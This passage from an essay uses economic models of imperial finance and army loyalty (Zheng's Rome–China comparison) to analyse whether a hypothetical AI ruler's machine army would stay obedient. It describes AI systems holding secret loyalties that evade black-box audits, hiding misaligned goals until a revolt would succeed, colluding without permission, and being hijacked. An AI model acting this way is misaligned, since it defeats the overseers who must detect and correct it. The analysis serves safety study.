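γ measures the entity's patience, from 0 to 1. A high tax gives people more this year but leaves less capital to tax later. Under a standard assumption about how people value extra consumption, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the people's patience. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which makes the best rate about 4 percent a year. If people are less willing to postpone consumption for the sake of growth, and capital would grow by 20 percent a year untaxed, the best rate rises to about 11 percent.

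In the model, a human government is strong enough to make the entity pay. An AI ruler would be both owner and government, so it would choose τ itself. Korinek and Lockwood consider an AI system that a government or non-profit runs for people's benefit. Under the first assumption, that system would hand over the same 4 percent voluntarily, but nothing in the mathematics makes a ruler with other goals do so.

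An AI ruler that owned everything would not need taxpayers, since it could take what it needed from its own factories. Binder compares this to governments that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people, and suggests that full automation could put every state in that position. The ruler would also have no outside lenders, because nobody else would have anything to lend. But if people, companies or other AI systems still owned mines, land or power plants, the ruler would have to tax them, trade with them or seize their property, and each of these has caused trouble for the rulers of empires.

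Money would lose most of its old uses. With no soldiers or suppliers to pay, an AI ruler would gain nothing by debasing its coinage. It could move steel and electricity directly where it wanted them, somewhat as Diocletian collected grain and sent it to the army. But it would still need some way to compare different uses of its resources, to decide whether a tonne of steel should go into guard robots or power stations. It would therefore still need accounts, though a capable AI system might keep much better ones than the Soviet planners did.

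An AI ruler would still face the budget constraint described at the start of this history, but in physical form. Each year it could use only as much energy, material and machine time as it produced or drew from its stocks. Just as a human ruler in difficulty could leave soldiers unpaid, an AI ruler could put off repairs, run its power plants too hard and let its robots wear out without replacing them. Machines would later break down, perhaps in many places at once if the ruler had built them at the same time.

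## Would an army that draws no wages stay obedient?

Unpaid soldiers were dangerous to an emperor because they could act together and choose another master. An army of machines would have no unpaid wages to resent, but a large one could still be strong enough to overthrow its ruler, and it might do so for reasons unrelated to pay. Rulers with human armies faced a similar problem, since an army strong enough to protect them was usually strong enough to replace them.

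### Zheng's soldier and farmer

Zheng (2015), in *Military Moral Hazard and the Fate of Empires*, asks why Rome gave its generals so much power and China gave its generals so little. Moral hazard here means the army's temptation to seize what it is supposed to guard.

The model has two players, a soldier who stands for the whole army and a farmer who stands for all civilians. A planner who cares only about their combined welfare decides how much power, x, to give the soldier, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how the two will divide the empire's wealth. The farmer then decides whether to work, which takes effort and may produce a harvest. With probability π, war breaks out with a neighbouring people. The soldier wins with probability f(x) and takes their wealth, but if he loses, they take the harvest.

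Finally, the soldier either accepts his agreed share or revolts. A revolt succeeds with probability g(x) and gives him everything, while a failed revolt leaves him with nothing. He therefore stays loyal if:

soldier's share ≥ g(x)

A soldier with a 20 percent chance of winning a revolt will not accept less than 20 percent of the wealth. The farmer can keep at most the rest, so a stronger army gives him less reason to work. The planner increases the soldier's power until the extra gains in war no longer make up for the lost harvests. At that point the soldier receives exactly what he could expect from a revolt, so loyalty and rebellion are equally attractive to him. Zheng considers this consistent with how often real armies revolted.

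The best level of power depends on an index:

θ = π / (1 − π) × (1 + ωb / ωa)

Here ωa is the empire's own harvest and ωb is the neighbour's wealth. The index is high for an empire that often fights rich enemies, and such an empire should give its army more power. A strong army is useful only in wartime, but the threat of a revolt discourages farmers in peacetime too.

If the farmer's possible effort costs are evenly spread, the planner chooses the x that maximises:

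(f(x) + 1/θ)² × (1 − g(x)²)

Suppose that f(x) and g(x) both equal x. With Zheng's index for Rome, 0.224, the best x is about 0.21, so the army receives about 21 percent of the wealth. With his index for early imperial China, 0.075, the army receives about 7 percent. The functions are invented, so the percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect.

### Rome and China compared

To estimate π, Zheng counted the battles in Wikipedia's lists and divided by the number of years. He found 119 Roman battles against foreign peoples between 200 BC and AD 476, and 35 Chinese ones between 221 BC and AD 280. He used the population of large cities as a stand-in for wealth.

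| Period | θ | Emperors who owed the throne to the army | Top generals executed per 100 emperors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 0.224 | 62% | 10 |
| Later Roman Empire | 0.148 | 50% | 22 |
| Imperial China as a whole | 0.203 | 20% | 21 |
| Qin and Han dynasties | 0.075 | 19% | 16 |
| Sui and Tang dynasties | 0.284 | 32% | 16 |

The index explains changes within each empire fairly well. Rome's index fell by half after 192, and Diocletian and Constantine later tried to balance the army with a civilian bureaucracy. The Sui and Tang emperors came from the high-index northern state in the table, and they gave frontier commanders unusual power.

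The model accounts less well for differences between the two empires. China's index for the whole imperial period is only about a tenth lower than Rome's, yet Chinese armies put emperors on the throne a third as often as Roman ones. Zheng attributes some of the mismatch to inherited institutions, which the model leaves out.

The data also give little support to Zheng's view that rich enemies explain the difference between Rome and early imperial China. If all of Rome's neighbours had been penniless, its index would have fallen only from 0.224 to 0.214. About 93 percent of the gap in the index therefore comes from the number of recorded battles. The city figures may understate the neighbours' wealth, since the Gauls and Britons count as having none. But Wikipedia may list Roman battles more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which would exaggerate the gap. The history is modest evidence for the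 index. The condition for loyalty is more useful here because it applies to any army that could gain from a revolt.

### An army with nothing to gain

An army with no interests of its own gains nothing from a successful revolt, so the ruler does not have to give it a share of the harvest to keep it loyal. The farmer can keep the whole harvest. Strengthening the army now improves defence without raising the risk of usurpation, so the planner gives it full power. In the Roman illustration, its chance of winning a war rises from 21 percent to 100 percent.

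Automating production while the soldiers are still human has a very different result. Zheng shows that as the effort needed for production falls towards zero, the best level of military power approaches 1, because nobody needs a reward for working. The army then receives everything. Zheng's planner doesn't mind this because it counts only the total, but a ruler would. An AI ruler that automated its farms and factories long before its army would be most exposed to its soldiers between those two steps.

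Machines with goals of their own would bring the old condition back in another form. Let A be the value, by the army's own goals, of what happens if it obeys, and W the value of what happens if it revolts and wins. If a failed revolt is worth nothing to it, the army obeys as long as:

A ≥ g × W

A human ruler can raise A by paying more. Abolishing wages does not reduce W, and money may not raise A for an army of machines. Suppose such an army rates the world under its ruler at 60 (A) and the world under its own control at 100 (W). It revolts only once its chance of winning exceeds 60 percent. As the ruler builds up the force and that chance rises from 30 to 59 percent, the army's behaviour does not change.

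A foreign enemy may help keep such an army obedient. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a strong outside threat makes soldiers more loyal, because rebels would have to defeat both the government and the state's enemies. An AI ruler of the whole world would spend the least on its military but would have no foreign enemy to keep its soldiers loyal. It could keep its forces small instead, since in Zheng's model an empire that never fights a foreign war should give its army almost no power.

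China's early Qing emperors had few dangerous neighbours, and their once formidable Manchu army turned into a hereditary welfare system. From 1839 to the end of the dynasty, Chinese forces lost 20 of 23 battles against Western powers and Japan.

An army can also betray its ruler by declining to fight a popular uprising, as Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Capable armies have less reason to save a dictator because they often survive a change of regime intact. A robot garrison could be in a similar position if the rebels intended to keep it running and its goals did not depend on who was in charge.

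### The case that machines would obey

Much of the argument that machine armies would be obedient comes from people who consider them a danger. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that AI could let a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company seize a country. Even dictators now need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them all with systems loyal to one person. Strikes would then lose much of their force, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped in the coup.

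Forethought does not claim that AI systems would be this loyal by default, and it expects pressure to make them follow the law as well. But a president, as commander-in-chief, has a plausible reason to insist that military systems obey presidential orders. In a crisis, a government might also deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. These arguments are about human leaders, but an AI ruler could have even more control over the design of its forces.

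A broader version of the argument draws on one common explanation of modern democracy, which is that governments needed huge numbers of ordinary men to fight as riflemen and had to offer them something in return. If machines do the fighting, rulers no longer need those men. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), published on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, had already discussed how authoritarian governments might use autonomous weapons against their own people to stay in power.

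The history behind this explanation is doubtful, since infantry with pikes and guns could beat armoured horsemen by about 1500, centuries before mass democracy. A hostile population can also make territory useless to an occupier by refusing to work or by sabotaging what others build. Full automation would remove the need for their labour but would not stop the sabotage. In any case, the argument shows only that a ruler might need fewer people, not that the machines replacing them would obey.

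In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for an extremely long time. William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) explains how this might work. A dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AI system whose goal is to enforce it. It builds police and military robots that follow the constitution and defer to this system in disputes. It also stores copies of the original system in several places, so that as the working versions learn and change, it can reload an original to check whether their goals are still the same.

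The original system could check the loyalty of its successors, which no human dynasty could do. Augustus could not examine the loyalty of third-century generals. But the check works only if the original system had the right goals and can recognise a fault in a successor that may be much more capable.

MacAskill also imagines Stalin making enough digital copies of himself to fill the government, the police and the army. He argues that such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. This is less convincing than the constitution example, because Stalin wanted power for himself. Each copy might want to be in charge, and as an army they could be as quarrelsome as the Roman officer corps. Copying produces loyalty only if the copies share an impersonal goal, such as enforcing a particular law, or all accept the same leader.

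The careers organisation 80,000 Hours accepts that an AI system could run a dead dictator's army and keep pursuing the dictator's goals. But if someone tried to set up such a regime when it was technically possible, it puts the chance of success at 5 percent. Its very rough estimate of the overall risk over the next century is below 1 percent. These figures are weak evidence that machines would disobey, because they partly reflect the resistance 80,000 Hours expects from the rest of the world.

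*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a loyal AI workforce that is possible only if AI does what its makers intend, though the paper does not assume that it will. The LessWrong essay *Extreme power concentration* explicitly assumes that researchers have solved the alignment problem and that AI reliably does what its operators want. This assumption is reasonable for studying what powerful people might do with obedient machines, but it cannot show that a ruler's machines would be obedient.

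### Loyal to someone else

A robot army could obey the wrong master if its AI systems had a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group while appearing to work normally for everyone else. In a scenario described by Forethought, the head of an AI company orders its systems to build the next generation with a secret loyalty to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to the one it builds. Years later, an army buys robots that run on a descendant of those systems. Inspecting the robots then may be too late, because the systems that helped design them could also have prepared them to pass the tests.

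*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models that researchers deliberately built with a limited secret loyalty. Auditors who see only a model's outputs and actions can miss such a loyalty. An AI ruler could also inspect its machines' inner workings, but it might have inherited those machines, or its own goals, from people who had planned ahead.

An outsider could also take over the machines after deployment. Forethought notes that human coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A hacker would likewise need to control only part of a robot army and disable or confuse the rest. Bribing a Roman legion took a lot of money and many conversations, but one software flaw could be enough to capture thousands of robots if they all run the same code.

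The report recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Chinese emperors divided their armies for the same reason. The Song dynasty had one branch of the bureaucracy administer soldiers and another dispatch them, while the Ming split the administration between five branches and had eunuchs watch the generals. Dividing an army makes it harder to seize all at once, but can also make it less effective.

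### Goals that drift apart

An AI ruler's forces could also disobey without serving any outsider. Training might give them goals that match the ruler's in ordinary situations but differ in rare ones. For example, a guard robot trained to prevent disorder might resist an order to abandon a province. The ruler might change its own goals while its older machines kept the previous ones. Or garrisons in different regions might learn from local experience and come to judge situations differently.

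METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that AI agents acted together without permission in a hacking incident. This is evidence about current models and does not predict how an AI ruler's army would behave.

Drift would matter most among units that had to act alone. Ancient empires had to trust their generals because messages travelled slowly, and the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu advised that a general in the field should not blindly obey his monarch. An AI ruler could send an order halfway round the world in about a tenth of a second, but enemies can cut the connection. Palladium's *War by Other Means* reports that jamming is so common in Ukraine that both sides control some drones through long optical fibres, which keep the operator in charge but limit the drone's range. Both armies have also used fully autonomous drones, which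 need no link and have killed people.

An AI ruler would have the same choice. It could control its machines closely and lose that control when the connection failed, or let them decide for themselves and rely on their goals to keep them obedient. The second option would make them more effective against a capable enemy but also more able to act against the ruler. This is Zheng's trade-off, with independence in place of political power.

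Such a ruler would also depend on its forces for information. A frontier garrison that wanted more machines could exaggerate the threat it faced, as human commanders have reason to do. The ruler could send a second system to check the reports, but this would work only if the two systems did not share the same fault.

### Missed pay and faulty goals

A mutiny over wages usually develops in the open. Soldiers know how much the government owes them and complain before they rebel. Officials can also add up the arrears, as Philip II's did before the sack of Antwerp. A ruler who finds the money can often end the dispute. Emperors who gave donatives were paying to prevent a revolt, and both sides understood the price.

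A fault in machines' goals may develop without warning. A system that intends to disobey later has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. Even a system with no such plan may not meet the situation that reveals the fault until the ruler depends on it. The ruler also has no obvious sum to pay. A ruler might settle with a disobedient force that wanted energy or computing power by handing them over. But if the force wanted a different constitution or ruler, the only settlement might be to give up the power that the army was supposed to protect.

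A fault could also affect every machine at once. Human soldiers who want to revolt have to find out who will join them, and each takes a risk by asking. Identical machines might all revolt without communicating. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 garrisons and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the ruler can expect about one faulty garrison, which the others can deal with. If all the garrisons run the same software, the expected number is still one, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ruler loses the whole army at once.

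Machines also have advantages over soldiers. Rulers could never read a soldier's mind, restore him to the state he was in last year, or rehearse a mutiny a thousand times to see what he would do, but an AI ruler could do something like this with its machines. Once it found a fault, it might repair every copy with the same update, whereas paying off 50,000 soldiers cost 50,000 times as much as paying off one. These advantages help little if the ruler does not know what to look for, or if the inspecting systems have the fault themselves.

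An army of machines would still cost money, since inspectors, spare forces, separate designs and upkeep all use resources. A ruler short of energy or chips might be tempted to cut inspections first, because the savings would be immediate and the harm might never appear. A fiscal squeeze could then make disobedience more likely even though no wages were owed.

### What each side would have to show

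An army of machines would not necessarily stay obedient just because it needs no wages. Its goals would have to match the ruler's even in untested situations, including one in which a revolt would succeed. Each new generation of machines would have to keep those goals, and outsiders would have to be unable to take control.

For a ruler that hopes to last, the standard is very high. If q is the chance in any one year that the army successfully turns on its ruler, the chance of surviving n years is:

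(1 − q)ⁿ

If the chance of a revolt is 1 percent a year, the ruler has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If it is 0.1 percent, the ruler has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to be realistic enough that the machines could not distinguish them from a real opportunity to revolt, which may be harder to achieve than running 3,000 trials.

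A subordinate system's goals might differ from its ruler's, but most differences would be too small to justify a revolt. Sceptics would also have to show that realistic training produces differences large enough to make a revolt worth the risk of failure, and that these differences can survive a ruler's attempts to find and correct them. Experiments on today's models can show that such faults are possible, but not how common they would be in systems that a much more capable AI had designed and inspected.

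A machine army would split an empire only if its forces in different provinces ended up with different goals or different masters. This could happen if each garrison's machines learned separately for years, or if the ruler had bought them from rival suppliers to protect against a shared fault. A breakaway garrison would also need its own power plants and a factory for spare parts, as Postumus needed the taxes of Gaul. If every machine turned on the ruler together, a new ruler would probably take over the same territory, as happened when Rome's Praetorian Guard replaced emperors without dividing the empire.
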